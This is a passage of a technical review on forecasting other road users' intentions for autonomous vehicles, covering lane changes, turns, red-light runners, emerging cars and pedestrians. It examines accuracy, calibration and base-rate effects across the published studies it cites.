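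The false-alarm rate is less certain than the base rate. Kılınç and colleagues sampled about 160 lane-keeping moments three times, so 1.7% is roughly eight mistakes in 480. With so few mistakes, the true rate could easily be between 0.9% and 3.3%. At a base rate of 2.7%, precision would then be between 44% and 75%.

An autonomous vehicle also tracks several cars at once. If each of six neighbouring cars independently had a 1.7% chance of triggering a false alarm at any moment, there would be at least one false alarm about 10% of the time. Most correct alarms would need no response either, because most drivers who change lane leave enough room, so a planner has to consider the size of the gap as well as the forecast.

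A realistic mix of cases inflates accuracy instead, as *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows. Its boosted trees reached 99.8% accuracy on highD when predicting one second ahead. But left changes and right changes were each outnumbered by lane keeping by about 250 to 1, so always predicting lane keeping would have been 99.2% accurate.

They therefore also report macro F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the three classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The predictor that never forecasts a lane change would get about 33%. Theirs got 93.6%, with about 90% for left changes and 91% for right ones. At three seconds, accuracy was still 99.1%, but F1 fell to 80% for left changes and 83% for right ones. If misses and false alarms were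 about equally common, their predictor missed roughly one left change in five at that range, and about one in five of its left-change alarms was false.

That precision is higher than the 60% worked out above, but the two results are compatible. Shi and colleagues tuned their alarm thresholds for rare events, whereas the filter picks the most probable of three labels after training on balanced data, which favours catching lane changes over avoiding false alarms. Shi and colleagues also tested on sites kept out of training, which is harder than holding back some vehicles from the same roads. And they date the lane change from an earlier moment, when the car is at least 0.2 m from the centre of its lane and keeps drifting for half a second, which is about 1.5 seconds before the crossing on the five-second curve. Their result is the strongest evidence here that a predictor can forecast some motorway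 lane changes three or more seconds before the crossing without raising too many false alarms.

Other features of these tests make the predictors look more accurate than they would be on the road, by an unknown amount. After filming, Krajewski and colleagues smoothed each vehicle's path using all of its recorded positions, including later ones, so the sideways speed at a given moment partly reflects what the car did next. The effect is probably small, but it matters most for the first few centimetres of a drift, which the early forecasts rely on. A vehicle on the road has no later positions to use, and its sensors measure a distant car less precisely than a drone overhead does.

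Longer horizons also shrink the sample. De Cristofaro and colleagues could use a lane change only if the car had already been in view for the forecast horizon plus the period of driving that the network takes as input. They had 9,517 such lane changes for a three-second horizon with one second of input, but only 3,835 for a six-second horizon with three seconds of input. A car at 120 km/h crosses the filmed stretch in under 13 seconds, so to be included in the longest setting it had to change lane in roughly the last 120 m. Lorries and slower cars stay in view longer, so they probably make up a larger share of the six-second sample than of ordinary traffic.

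### Probabilities that fit the test but not the road

Kılınç and colleagues checked calibration by sorting their forecasts into ten groups by the predicted probability of a lane change. They compared the average predicted probability in each group with the share of cars that did change lane, then averaged the gaps. The average gap was 5.6 percentage points for the boosted-tree version and 9.3 for the Gaussian version.

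They then tried three standard corrections. The best was isotonic regression, which uses held-back data to learn a rising step function that converts each raw probability into an adjusted one. It cut the average gap to 2.2 points for the boosted trees and 3.6 for the Gaussian version, and accuracy hardly changed. Errors can be larger than the average at some probabilities, though. For example, when the uncorrected boosted trees gave a probability between 20% and 40%, lane changes were considerably more common than that.

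The two-point gap was measured on a test set with equal numbers of left changes, right changes and lane-keeping moments. Two-thirds of its moments therefore came before a lane change, compared with about 2.7% on the road. Calibration does not carry over from one mix to the other. The odds are 2 to 1 in favour of a lane change in the test set and about 36 to 1 against it on the road, and this factor of 72 determines the size of the error.

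If a model's forecasts are perfectly calibrated on the test set, a 50% forecast would therefore come true about 1.4% of the time in ordinary traffic, and a 95% forecast about 21% of the time. A planner that used these forecasts uncorrected would brake for many cars that were staying in their lanes.

Engineers can correct for this by dividing the odds by 72 if they know the base rate. But the base rate is higher before an exit than on an empty, straight stretch of road, and it presumably changes with the time of day and traffic density. A single correction for all roads would leave the probabilities too low in some places and too high in others.

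### Harder roads: ramps

Straight motorway is about the easiest place to forecast a lane change. Scores drop at entries and exits, as the table shows. The table also includes a second model, which an overlapping team designed to do better at ramps (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction*).

| Predictor | Measure | Horizon | Straight road (highD) | Ramps (exiD) |
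|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abouras and Elias | Accuracy, balanced classes | 1 s | 97.8% | 82.8% |
| Abouras and Elias | Accuracy, balanced classes | 4 s | 94.6% | 76.9% |
| Shi and colleagues, first model | Macro F1 | 1 s | 93.6% | 90.0% |
| Shi and colleagues, first model | Macro F1 | 3 s | 87.6% | 78.2% |
| Shi and colleagues, second model | Macro F1 | 3 s | 88.7% | 85.3% |

For every row, the researchers retrained the model on ramp data before testing it on ramps. A model trained only on data from straight motorway would probably do worse on ramps.

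Lane changes are much more common near ramps, which should improve precision, but the extra errors outweigh this benefit. Abouras and Elias also trained a simpler model that only had to separate lane changes from lane keeping. At four seconds it caught 82.5% of the changes, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the lane-keeping moments. Lane changes made up nearly 12% of their frames at ramps, so about 41% of the model's alarms would be right. Their main model was also slow. It took about a second to produce a forecast, which leaves no warning time at a one-second horizon, whereas the filter by Kılınç and colleagues takes about 0.02 milliseconds per frame.

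Abouras and Elias looked at random examples of wrong forecasts and found that the model had detected real, noticeable movement towards the next lane, but the cars had not changed lane by the end of the horizon. This is easy to understand on a ramp that is about to end, where a driver will certainly merge but the timing is uncertain because it depends on the gaps that other drivers leave.

The second model by Shi and colleagues supports this explanation. It adds measures of how the situation is developing, such as whether the gap in the next lane is opening or closing, and whether it will last long enough for the car to get in. Removing the measures of whether the move was feasible lowered macro F1 at three seconds by 2.7 points at ramps but only 0.7 on straight road. A transformer given only the raw movements scored only 65% at ramps. Information about the surrounding traffic improves forecasts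 modestly on an open motorway and much more where drivers have to change lane.

### From motorways to city streets

Motorway scores are a poor guide to how well an autonomous vehicle would foresee late lane changes near a junction. The most obvious difference is speed. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which extracts test scenarios from highD for automated cars limited to 60 km/h, notes that highD contains mainly faster traffic. Lane changes seem somewhat harder to forecast in slower motorway traffic. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention and Trajectory* (Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the intention of every vehicle in a scene at once. It reached accuracies of 90% and 91% on the two NGSIM motorways, where average speeds stayed below about 75 km/h. Those roads still had no traffic lights, parked cars or turning lanes. NGSIM also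 includes recordings of two city streets, one in Los Angeles and one in Atlanta, so some material for urban tests has existed for two decades.

Drivers also change lanes for different reasons near a junction. On a motorway they mostly move over to overtake or to let others pass. Near a junction they move because they need the turning lane, because a van is blocking theirs, or because one queue is shorter. These reasons make a junction more like a ramp than a straight motorway, so the ramp scores are the better starting point. A good map would help by showing where each lane leads, and so would indicators, which a vehicle's cameras can often see but the drone data lack. But buses and vans can block the view of a vehicle at street level. Kılınç and colleagues simulated missing data on neighbouring vehicles, but nearly all their tests kept the movement of the car being forecast fully visible,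 and in a queue that movement is often hidden.

Lane changes are also harder to forecast near a junction, because a car drifting left may be changing lane or starting to turn. The two call for different responses, and a predictor with only three labels can't distinguish them.

How much lane-change forecasts matter for safety depends on what the other driver does after cutting in. Suppose an autonomous vehicle is travelling at 40 mph and a car moves in 7.6 m ahead of it, the median gap that Alhuraish and colleagues measured in front of Waymo cars. If the other car is 5 mph slower, early recognition of the move is enough. The autonomous vehicle can wait until the move is plain, react in half a second and brake at a comfortable 0.89 m/s², matching the other car's speed after about three seconds with nearly 4 m to spare.

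A driver who cuts in near a junction may brake at once for a red light or a queue. If the other car enters the lane at the same 40 mph and immediately brakes at 7 m/s², an autonomous vehicle that brakes equally hard after the same half-second reaction still hits it at a closing speed of about 8 mph. If the autonomous vehicle had started to slow at 1.89 m/s² one second before the other car braked, it would have stopped about 5 m short of that car.

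## Forecasting turns at intersections

A turn is easier to forecast than a lane change in one respect, because every driver who reaches a junction has to go straight, turn or stop within a few seconds, and the layout often rules out some of these. Tang, Khokhar and Gupta (2015), in *Turn Prediction at Generalized Intersections*, recorded a car at five T-junctions and one crossroads, where the driver had 1.85 choices on average and random guessing would have been right 54% of the time.

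The difficulty is that the most reliable cues appear last.

### Which cues appear when

| Cue | When it appears | Can another vehicle see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lane and its markings | Once the car is in its final lane | Yes, with a good map or a clear view of the arrows |
| Turn signal | When the driver chooses, if at all | Yes, unless something hides the lamp |
| Slowing | Over the last few tens of metres | Yes |
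| Drift within the lane, change of heading | In the last few metres | Yes, if its sensors are precise enough |
| Driver's head and gaze | At varying times, often before the car's movement changes | Rarely; it usually takes a camera inside the car |

A car in a lane marked for right turns only will almost certainly turn right, but the markings on a shared lane don't show which of the permitted directions a car will take. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 survey, gives the example of a lane marked for both straight and left, where one past path has several possible futures.

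Slowing narrows it down, though less than one might expect. Klingelschmitt, Platho and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Behavior and Situation Information for Reliably Estimating Multiple Intentions*, recorded two drivers approaching seven city junctions 37 times in all. Between 15 and 20 m from the stop line, the speeds of drivers about to turn right overlapped heavily with the speeds of those going straight or stopping for a red light. The researchers therefore calculated how fast the car would be going at the stop line if it kept braking at the same rate:

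(speed at the line)² = (speed now)² − 2 × deceleration × distance

A car 20 m from the line and travelling at 9 m/s (about 20 mph) is probably going straight if it isn't braking, because it will cross the line at that speed. If it is braking at 1.5 m/s², it will cross at about 4.6 m/s (10 mph), a plausible speed for a turn. If it is braking at 2.5 m/s², it will stop before the line. In a small test on 14 right turns and six straight crossings, the predicted crossing speed distinguished the two manoeuvres better than speed and acceleration did as separate inputs.

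The car's rate of rotation is a strong sign of a turn, but Klingelschmitt and colleagues left it out because it changes noticeably only just before and during the turn. By then, a predictor is recognising the turn early rather than anticipating it.

### How often drivers signal

A turn signal is the only one of these cues meant to tell others what the driver intends, and it can come on while the car is still moving straight at full speed. But *Characteristics of turn signal use at intersections in baseline naturalistic driving* (2015), which followed 108 drivers on ordinary trips, found that they failed to signal 25% of their left turns and 29% of their right turns. It concluded that the signal alone may be too unreliable to forecast a car's path.

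Rates of turn signal use vary widely elsewhere. *Investigation of factors affecting turn signal usage at modern roundabouts* (2023) compiles several of these rates and adds new counts from Doha. The Ohio figure comes from *Turn Signal Usage Rate Results* (2012), a field study of 12,000 vehicles.

| Place | Share of drivers who signalled |
|---|---|
| Intersections in British Columbia | 76% (from 54% to 95%) |
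| Dayton, Ohio | about 75% |
| Intersections in Vietnam | 68% |
| T-junctions with stop signs in Michigan | 48% |
| Roundabouts in Doha, left-turning drivers | 37% |

Drivers signal more often when there is oncoming traffic. In Michigan the rate was 63% with oncoming traffic and 44% without. Among the 108 drivers, signalling was about five times as likely on larger roads as on local ones, so the average may understate how often drivers signal at a busy city junction. In *Prevalence and Self-regulation of Drivers’ Secondary Task Engagement*, Ismaeel (2021) examined 1,630 trips through European intersections and found that drivers signalled less when they were busy with something other than driving. A predictor that relies on the signal is therefore likely to do worse with distracted drivers, who are also more dangerous.

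### A car slows in a shared lane

Suppose an autonomous vehicle is waiting to pull out of a side street. A car approaches from the left with its turn signal off, in a lane marked for both straight and right. The car will either turn right into the side street, leaving the way clear, or go straight and pass directly in front of the autonomous vehicle.

Bayes' rule, which the lane-change filter applied frame by frame, can also combine these cues. Each cue multiplies the odds of a turn by the share of turning drivers who show it, divided by the share of drivers going straight who show it. If 30% of cars in this lane turn right, the starting odds are 3 to 7. The 29% in the table is the measured share of right turns made without a signal, and the other percentages are illustrative.

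| Time before the stop line | Cue | Turning drivers | Drivers going straight | Ratio | Probability of a turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Shared lane | – | – | – | 30% |
| 5.2 s (40 m) | No signal | 29% | 98% | 0.30 | 11% |
| 2.9 s (20 m) | Starts to brake at 1.5 m/s² | 60% | 10% | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 s (5 m) | Moves to the right of its lane | 50% | 5% | 10 | 88% |

The missing signal lowers the probability of a turn to 11%, and braking only brings it back to about 50%. A turn becomes fairly certain less than a second before the car reaches the line, when it has already started to move sideways. Even then, there is a 12% chance that the car will go straight, so the autonomous vehicle should wait another second or two until the car is clearly turning.

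With the signal on, the same sum gives 94% at 40 m, more than five seconds before the line, if 2% of drivers going straight have left a signal flashing by mistake. A visible signal is worth about four seconds of warning here. (The 29% counts drivers who never signalled. Some who will signal have not done so 40 m out, so at that distance a missing signal is weaker evidence than the table suggests.)

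Braking is weaker evidence of a turn when the car ahead is braking too, because perhaps half of the drivers going straight would also slow down. The ratio would then fall from 6 to 1.2, and the probability of a turn after braking would be 13% instead of 43%. Klingelschmitt and colleagues designed their predictor to address this problem. It separately estimates whether a red light or a slower car in front explains the braking, then combines that estimate with the car's movement.

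Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the cues are independent once the manoeuvre is known. They probably aren't, since a driver who forgets to signal may also brake late. A predictor trained on whole sequences can learn this kind of correlation, but it needs enough examples of drivers who both fail to signal and brake late.

### Accuracy on the approach

Few studies report how accuracy changes as a car gets closer to the junction. The table shows three that give a distance or a time. The third, *Generalizable intention prediction of human drivers at intersections* (Phillips, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017), used an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps.

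| Study | Point of the forecast | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | Up to 150 m before the junction | over 85% |
| Klingelschmitt and colleagues | 3 s before the stop line | over 80% |
| Klingelschmitt and colleagues | 1.5 s before the stop line | 91.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | 2.8 m before the junction | 90.6% |
| Tang and colleagues | On entering the junction | 93.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | 5.6 m into the junction | 96.8% |

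Tang and colleagues report over 90% accuracy 1.6 seconds before the intersection, at a distance of 2.8 m. A car that takes 1.6 seconds to cover that distance is moving at about 4 mph, barely faster than walking pace. At 25 mph, the same distance would give a quarter of a second of warning. Some of the errors came from cars that had not begun to turn at the time of the forecast, which suggests that the method mostly recognised turns already under way.

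The forecasts by Klingelschmitt and colleagues are more useful to a moving vehicle, because they come earlier and at normal city speeds. They also distinguish stopping for a red light from turning. But the 91.9% accuracy comes from 34 correct forecasts out of 37, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere between 79% and 97%. The predictor also used traffic light states that people had labelled by hand from the video, and a vehicle on the road would not have those labels.

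At 150 m, a car travelling at 40 mph is more than eight seconds from the junction and often has not begun to slow down. If Phillips and colleagues could forecast its turn at that range, some of the information must have come from something other than its deceleration, probably the lane it was in. This would be anticipation in the full sense, and useful, but a car's lane is little help in predicting what its driver will do when that lane allows more than one movement.

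Turns are hard to forecast from movement alone. *IntentNet* (2021), which detects vehicles and forecasts their paths from lidar data, became slightly worse at both tasks when it also had to label each vehicle's behaviour. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of predicting behaviour from motion alone. Path forecasts do improve when the behaviour labels are accurate. In *Human Driver Behavior Prediction based on UrbanFlow* (2019), adding forecasts of a driver's direction and willingness to yield cut the mean squared error of the predicted path from 3.71 to 0.89.

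A predictor also needs enough time to observe a car. The LSTM in *EMT* (2025) predicted which of 11 intentions a vehicle would have over the next second. Its F1 score for vehicles about to reverse was about 5% after one second of observation and 76% after two. Turning differs from reversing, but a predictor has the same problem when a car has just come out from behind a bus, because it has observed the car only briefly.

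It is much less certain how well these methods would work at junctions they weren't trained on. Tang and colleagues trained on 80% of their recordings and tested on the rest, but they didn't hold out any junctions, so the test cars drove through junctions already in the training data. Klingelschmitt and colleagues had only seven junctions, though they chose measurements that don't depend on a junction's shape. They note that an earlier method, which learned typical speed profiles, barely generalized from one intersection to another.

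*Open-set Intersection Intention Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2021) treats the possible intentions as open-ended, rather than as a fixed choice of left, straight or right, because junctions differ so much in size and layout. This seems the right way to set up the task, since "left" does not identify which road a vehicle will take at a junction with two roads on the left. The work covered 98 real junctions and 145 simulated ones, far more than the handful in the older studies.

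### A score of 99.71%, two seconds ahead

One recent result is far above all of these. Zaki and Elias (2026), in *INTENT*, trained an LSTM to forecast whether a car will go straight, turn left or turn right, two seconds before the event. They report 99.71% accuracy on inD, a set of drone recordings of road users at German intersections. (Similar recordings exist for a junction with traffic lights in China, in *SIND* (2022).)

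The result shows that a network can label these manoeuvres almost perfectly under the conditions of one test, but not that it can anticipate them. Several kinds of evidence could make this accuracy possible. Two seconds before the stop line, the car in the worked example had been braking for almost a second. A car in a turn-only lane would have revealed its direction even earlier. If the forecast time is measured to a point inside the junction, the car may already be turning when the network makes its forecast.

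The size of the gap is a reason for caution. An accuracy of 99.71% means about three errors in a thousand, compared with 80 or 90 in a thousand for Tang and for Klingelschmitt when the car is closest to the line. Better networks and more data account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because turning drivers in shared lanes who don't signal look much like drivers who are going straight. Scores this high are also easy to get when parts of one car's path end up in both the training and the test data, a common mistake with recorded traffic.

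A convincing test of anticipation would use only cars that are in shared lanes and have not yet slowed down or moved sideways, at junctions that were not in the training data. A score of 80% on that test would be more impressive than 99.71% on an easier one. The test would also measure recall and precision for each manoeuvre, because turns have the same base-rate problem as lane changes.

Two seconds would still be useful because it is just enough time for an emergency stop at 40 mph, but it is too short for an autonomous vehicle deciding whether to make its own left turn.

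### Cameras that watch the driver

The clearest evidence of anticipation comes from inside the turning car. The best-known project is Brain4Cars, which began with *Car that Knows Before You Do* (2015). Drivers usually check the traffic beside them before changing lane and scan the cross traffic at intersections, so the researchers filmed the driver's face and tracked its movements. A second camera filmed the road, while GPS and a map showed whether an intersection was ahead. They recorded ten people driving a total of 1,180 miles on city roads and motorways, according to *Brain4Cars* (2016).

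*Driving maneuvers prediction based on cognition-driven and data-driven method* (2018) reports that the project's network reached a precision of 90.5% and a recall of 87.4%, forecasting manoeuvres an average of 3.16 seconds ahead. The paper's own network did slightly better, with a precision of 91.7%, a recall of 90.7% and an average of 3.30 seconds. Three seconds before the manoeuvre, many of the cars would still have been driving straight.

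Turns made up only a small part of the data, however. *Looking Inside Out* (2023) counts 113 turns in the public recordings, against 247 lane changes and 234 cases of driving straight, so the averages mostly describe lane changes. The map also helps to tell turns from lane changes, because a driver who looks left with no junction ahead is not about to turn.

*Visual Area of Interests based Multimodal Trajectory Prediction for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) measured when a network correctly forecast a manoeuvre, relative to the moment the driver began to steer. With only the vehicle's movement as input, the network identified the manoeuvre after steering had started. When the researchers added where the driver was looking, the forecast came before the steering, shortly after the driver's gaze moved to a new area.

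Gaze is far from a complete guide to a driver's next manoeuvre, though, because drivers also look at things unrelated to where they are going. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) used an eye tracker and a forward-facing camera to distinguish seven manoeuvres, including turns, lane changes and U-turns. Accuracy was 68% without gaze and about 74% with it.

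Some researchers have recorded drivers' brain activity on real roads. *Mind2Drive* (2026) explains that forecasts based on a vehicle's observable motion depend on that motion having started, so they miss the earlier stages of an intention. Other researchers use only simple signals from the car. *BLInD* (2026) forecasts the car's next two seconds of travel from its speed, path curvature, vehicle type and indicators. A forecast can take as little as 0.87 milliseconds.

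All of these systems forecast what the driver of their own car will do. An autonomous vehicle across the junction can't use that driver's gaze or steering input unless the driver's car transmits them. It might sometimes see a turned head through the windscreen, but not dependably at 40 m, at night or in glare. The lead times from in-car cameras are therefore a poor guide to how early an autonomous vehicle can forecast what other cars will do.

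### U-turns, wrong lanes and junctions without lights

A predictor whose only labels are left, straight and right cannot classify a U-turn correctly. Tang and colleagues use these labels and dropped the three U-turns from their recordings. Zaki and Elias use the same labels. Where traffic drives on the right, a U-turn starts like a left turn. An oncoming car that turns left crosses an autonomous vehicle's path and leaves by the side street, while one that makes a U-turn ends up in front of the vehicle, moving slowly in the same direction. Signals help a little, but drivers use the same signal for a U-turn and a left turn. In Doha, 46% of drivers making a U-turn signalled as they entered the roundabout, the highest rate of any manoeuvre.

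Turns from the wrong lane are harder to forecast because the earliest cue, the driver's choice of lane, is misleading. The later cues are often missing too. In the Doha study, only 22% of drivers in the wrong lane signalled on entry, compared with 35% of those in the correct one. A predictor that assumes drivers always obey lane markings gives such a turn a probability of zero, and by Bayes' rule no amount of braking or drifting can then raise it. If it starts at 1% instead, the three cues from the worked example raise the probability to about 15%. That is above the 9% at which precautionary braking becomes worthwhile if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Drivers also go straight on from turning lanes, as happened in the 2022 crash of a left-turning Cruise robotaxi.

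At junctions without traffic lights, slowing is much weaker evidence of which way a driver will go. Everyone is supposed to brake for a stop sign, whatever their direction, so the ratio for braking in the worked example would be close to 1. Low speeds partly make up for this by giving the autonomous vehicle more time to react. But the vehicle also has to forecast whether the other driver will give way, so *UrbanFlow* trains its network to predict direction and yielding as two separate intentions.

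At a roundabout, an autonomous vehicle must also predict which exit another driver will take. Zyner, Worrall and Nebot (2018), in *A Recurrent Neural Network Solution for Predicting Driver Intention at Unsignalized Intersections*, tested a network on a roundabout using vehicle tracks from lidar, a kind of data that an autonomous vehicle can collect itself. A turn signal before the exit would show the driver's choice early, but only 35% of the drivers in Doha used one as they left.

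## Forecasting crossing traffic: red-light runners, emerging cars and pedestrians

Unlike a driver about to turn, a driver about to run a red light often gives no sign except that the car is still going too fast to stop. When an autonomous vehicle has a green light, the cross street should have a red one, so the vehicle needs to predict whether a car approaching from the side will stop.

### Drivers who run red lights and stop signs

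The most useful measurement is how hard the driver would have to brake, from this moment on, to stop at the line:

required deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × distance to the stop line)

Suppose two cars approach a red light at 40 mph. At 60 m from the stop line, one driver starts to brake just hard enough to stop there, and the other stays at 40 mph.

| Distance to the line | Time left at a steady 40 mph | Required deceleration, braking car | Required deceleration, car at steady speed |
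|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 3.4 s | 2.7 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² |
| 40 m | 2.2 s | 2.7 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| 30 m | 1.7 s | 2.7 m/s² | 5.3 m/s² |
| 20 m | 1.1 s | 2.7 m/s² | 8.0 m/s² |

At about 23 m, or 1.3 seconds, before the line, the second car could no longer stop in time even with hard braking on a dry road (7 m/s²). The violation is then certain, and no learned predictor is needed to predict it. If the two vehicles' paths cross 15 m beyond the line, the collision is still 2.1 seconds away. An autonomous vehicle at 40 mph needs 1.8 seconds for an emergency stop, so it has just enough time if nothing hides the other car. A learned predictor is useful for the second or so before that point, when the driver could still stop but probably won't.

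In *Behavior Classification Algorithms at Intersections and Validation using Naturalistic Data*, Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues (2011) tried to separate violators from compliant drivers at a junction in Christiansburg, Virginia. Radar had recorded about three million approaches there by drivers unaware of the experiment. The researchers counted drivers as violators if they crossed the stop line after the light turned red and continued at least 3 m within half a second. They kept 1,673 violations and 13,724 approaches in which the driver stopped. Some violators may have crossed in the first instant of red, before any cross traffic had moved, so not every violation was necessarily dangerous.

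The study tested two methods of classifying drivers as violators or compliant. The first used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two groups of examples by the widest margin. It labelled the car ten times a second from its distance, speed and acceleration, and a filter combined the labels over time. The second used two hidden Markov models, one trained on violators and one on compliant drivers, and compared how probable the last second of driving was under each. Its inputs included the deceleration required to stop. Both methods had to give a final answer 1.6 seconds before the car was due at the junction or 10 m away from it, whichever came first.

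In the newer study in the table, *Prediction of Drivers’ Red-Light Running Behaviour in Connected Vehicle Environments* (2024), Komol, Elhenawy and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise violations from the position and speed data of 355 cars in Ipswich, Australia. The table gives the LSTM's results with three seconds of data.

| Method | Junctions | Point of forecast | Violators caught | False alarms among drivers who stopped |
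|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoude and colleagues, support vector machine | 1 | 1.6 s before arrival | 74% | 5.1% |
| Aoude and colleagues, support vector machine, more sensitive setting | 1 | 1.6 s before arrival | 90% | 11.2% |
| Aoude and colleagues, hidden Markov models | 1 | 1.6 s before arrival | 95% | 11.2% |
| Komol and colleagues, LSTM | 29 | 20 m before the line | 80% | 28% |

These figures are all imprecise. Aoude and colleagues tested on 400 approaches, so the 5.1% comes from at most 20 mistakes. The test drivers also used the same junction as the training drivers. Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues (2012), in *Driver Behavior Classification at Intersections and Validation on Large Naturalistic Data Set*, report that both methods also significantly outperformed three traditional ones.

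Komol and colleagues found only 40 violations in the trial, ten of them in the test set. Their published scores imply that the LSTM correctly flagged eight of the ten but also flagged 31 of the 111 drivers who stopped, so about one alarm in five was right. Its overall accuracy was 73%, whereas always predicting a stop would have scored 92%. A car 20 m from the line at 40 mph is also only 1.1 seconds away, and if it hadn't slowed by then, the deceleration needed to stop would be enough to identify it. Komol and colleagues list earlier studies with accuracies of up to 97.9%, but point out that such studies covered few sites or had little data from ordinary driving.

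The rarer violations are, the smaller the share of alarms that are correct. About one in nine of the approaches that Aoude and colleagues kept was a violation, and at that rate 64% of the support vector machine's alarms would be correct at the less sensitive setting. If one in a hundred drivers facing a red light ran it, only 13% would be correct. Slowing gently would still be worthwhile if the two vehicles were on course to collide, because a side-on collision at speed is far more than ten times as bad as a moment of light braking.

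Even more false alarms are acceptable in a junction's signal system than in a vehicle. Komol and colleagues describe a radar system called Hold the Red, which tracks vehicles up to 150 m from the stop line and keeps the opposing signals red for longer when it predicts a violation. They cite an estimate that it could cut red-light-running crashes by about a third. A false alarm delays the waiting drivers slightly but doesn't make anyone brake in moving traffic.

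Stop signs are harder in one way, because many drivers slow down without stopping. *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults* distinguishes a full stop from a rolling stop, in which the driver brakes clearly but passes the line at less than 5 mph, and from no stop at all. The required deceleration identifies a driver who doesn't brake, as it does at a red light, but it is nearly useless for identifying a rolling stop. If two drivers brake at 2.5 m/s², one to a standstill at the line and the other to 5 mph, their speeds differ by less than 1 mph when each is 10 m from the line, which is about two seconds before the second car crosses it.

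### Cars that creep out of side roads and driveways

A driver leaving a side road or driveway often edges forward to see past parked cars, which looks much like the start of pulling out. Suppose one car creeps forward at a steady 1 m/s and another accelerates from rest at 2 m/s². After half a second both are moving at the same speed, and after one second both have moved 1 m. An autonomous vehicle can hardly tell them apart until about then. If the second car started 2 m short of the autonomous vehicle's lane, it enters the lane 0.4 seconds later.

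How much this matters depends on where the autonomous vehicle is when the other car sets off. At 25 mph, an autonomous vehicle less than about 11 m away will pass before the other car reaches its lane. If it is more than about 26 m away, it can spend a second recognising the movement and still stop. Between those distances, braking can only reduce the force of the collision, unless the other driver stops. The vehicle covers that stretch in 1.3 seconds, and recognising the movement half a second sooner would shorten the stretch by more than a third.

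A driver who had seen the autonomous vehicle would be unlikely to pull out with two seconds to spare, since the National Academies' guidelines allow 7.5 seconds for a left turn out of a side road. The danger comes mostly from drivers who haven't looked, and a vehicle's speed doesn't show whether its driver has. It is also a forecasting error to expect a creeping car to keep going when it is about to stop. One of the Zoox robotaxi crashes in 2025 came after the robotaxi misjudged a car at a driveway.

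There is little research on this problem, and none of the closest studies deals with driveways. In *Development of a Real-time Prediction Model of Driver Behavior at Intersections*, Tan, Elliott and Flannagan used the changing speeds of left-turning cars to forecast whether the driver would stop before turning. They expected a car's motion to reveal the driver's intention only over a short time. Komol and colleagues report that a network by Zyner and colleagues gave 1.3 seconds of warning before a potential conflict at junctions without signals. An emergency stop from 25 mph takes all of that time.

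### Will the pedestrian cross?

Most research on pedestrians uses two sets of dashcam recordings. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) has 346 clips, each five to ten seconds long, from several places in North America and Europe. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) has more than six hours of video with 1,842 labelled pedestrians, but all of it comes from Toronto in clear weather, as *TrajFusionNet* (2025) points out. More recent sets include STIP, which covers busy intersections in eight cities in California and Michigan, and Urban-PIP, which adds more cameras. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2025) uses the front-camera part of Urban-PIP alongside JAAD and PIE.

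The basic label is whether the person crosses in front of the car. The PIE dataset also distinguishes the intention to cross from the act, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of such datasets. Someone who waits at the kerb for a gap that never comes intends to cross but doesn't. Most tests score predictions of the act. In the usual test, which *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) follows, the predictor gets 16 frames of video, about half a second, and must forecast whether the person will start to cross one to two seconds later.

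JAAD shows how much the choice of pedestrians affects the score. Its makers labelled the behaviour of 686 people near the road, of whom 495 crossed. The full set adds 2,100 bystanders who didn't. The network in *ACIT* (2025) reached 70% accuracy on the smaller group and 89% on the full set. But 72% of the smaller group crossed, so always answering "crosses" would do about as well there, and always answering "doesn't cross" would be right for 82% of the full set. (The test clips may contain a slightly different mix.)

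Precision and recall are more informative. On the full set, the predictor in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) correctly predicted 78% of the crossings (recall), and 74% of its crossing predictions were right (precision). Two older predictors had recall of 73% and 83%, but precision of only 27% and 42%. The newer predictor's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the pedestrians who didn't cross. If only one pedestrian in twenty crossed, as might happen along a busy pavement, the same error rates would give a precision of about 41%.

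### Longer forecasts, and a change of city

Vinkestijn and You (2026), in *GLANCE-LT*, asked how far ahead such forecasts can reach. They counted what the pedestrians in PIE were doing four seconds before the event:

| Behaviour four seconds before | People who crossed | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Head turned to the road | 73% | 37% |
| Standing still | 34% | 64% |
| Moving towards the road | 38% | 30% |

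Movement towards the road clearly separates pedestrians who cross from those who don't only in the last two seconds. Predicting earlier is anticipation in the strict sense, because it has to rely on signs of planning. These signs are fairly weak. About 27% of the pedestrians in this test crossed, so by Bayes' rule a turned head raises the probability of crossing to 42%. If the person is also walking rather than standing, it rises to 57%, assuming the two cues are independent.

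To use these cues, Vinkestijn and You adapted a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and produces text. They gave it eight video frames with a red box around the pedestrian and a list of seven things to check, such as gaze, traffic lights and other people crossing. They then took the model's probability for the answer "yes" and combined it with the output of TrEP, an existing predictor that uses only the pedestrian's position in the image and the car's speed.

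The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen pedestrian who crossed received a higher score than one who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The researchers trained every model only on PIE, using events two to four seconds ahead.

| Predictor | Tested on | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP | PIE | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
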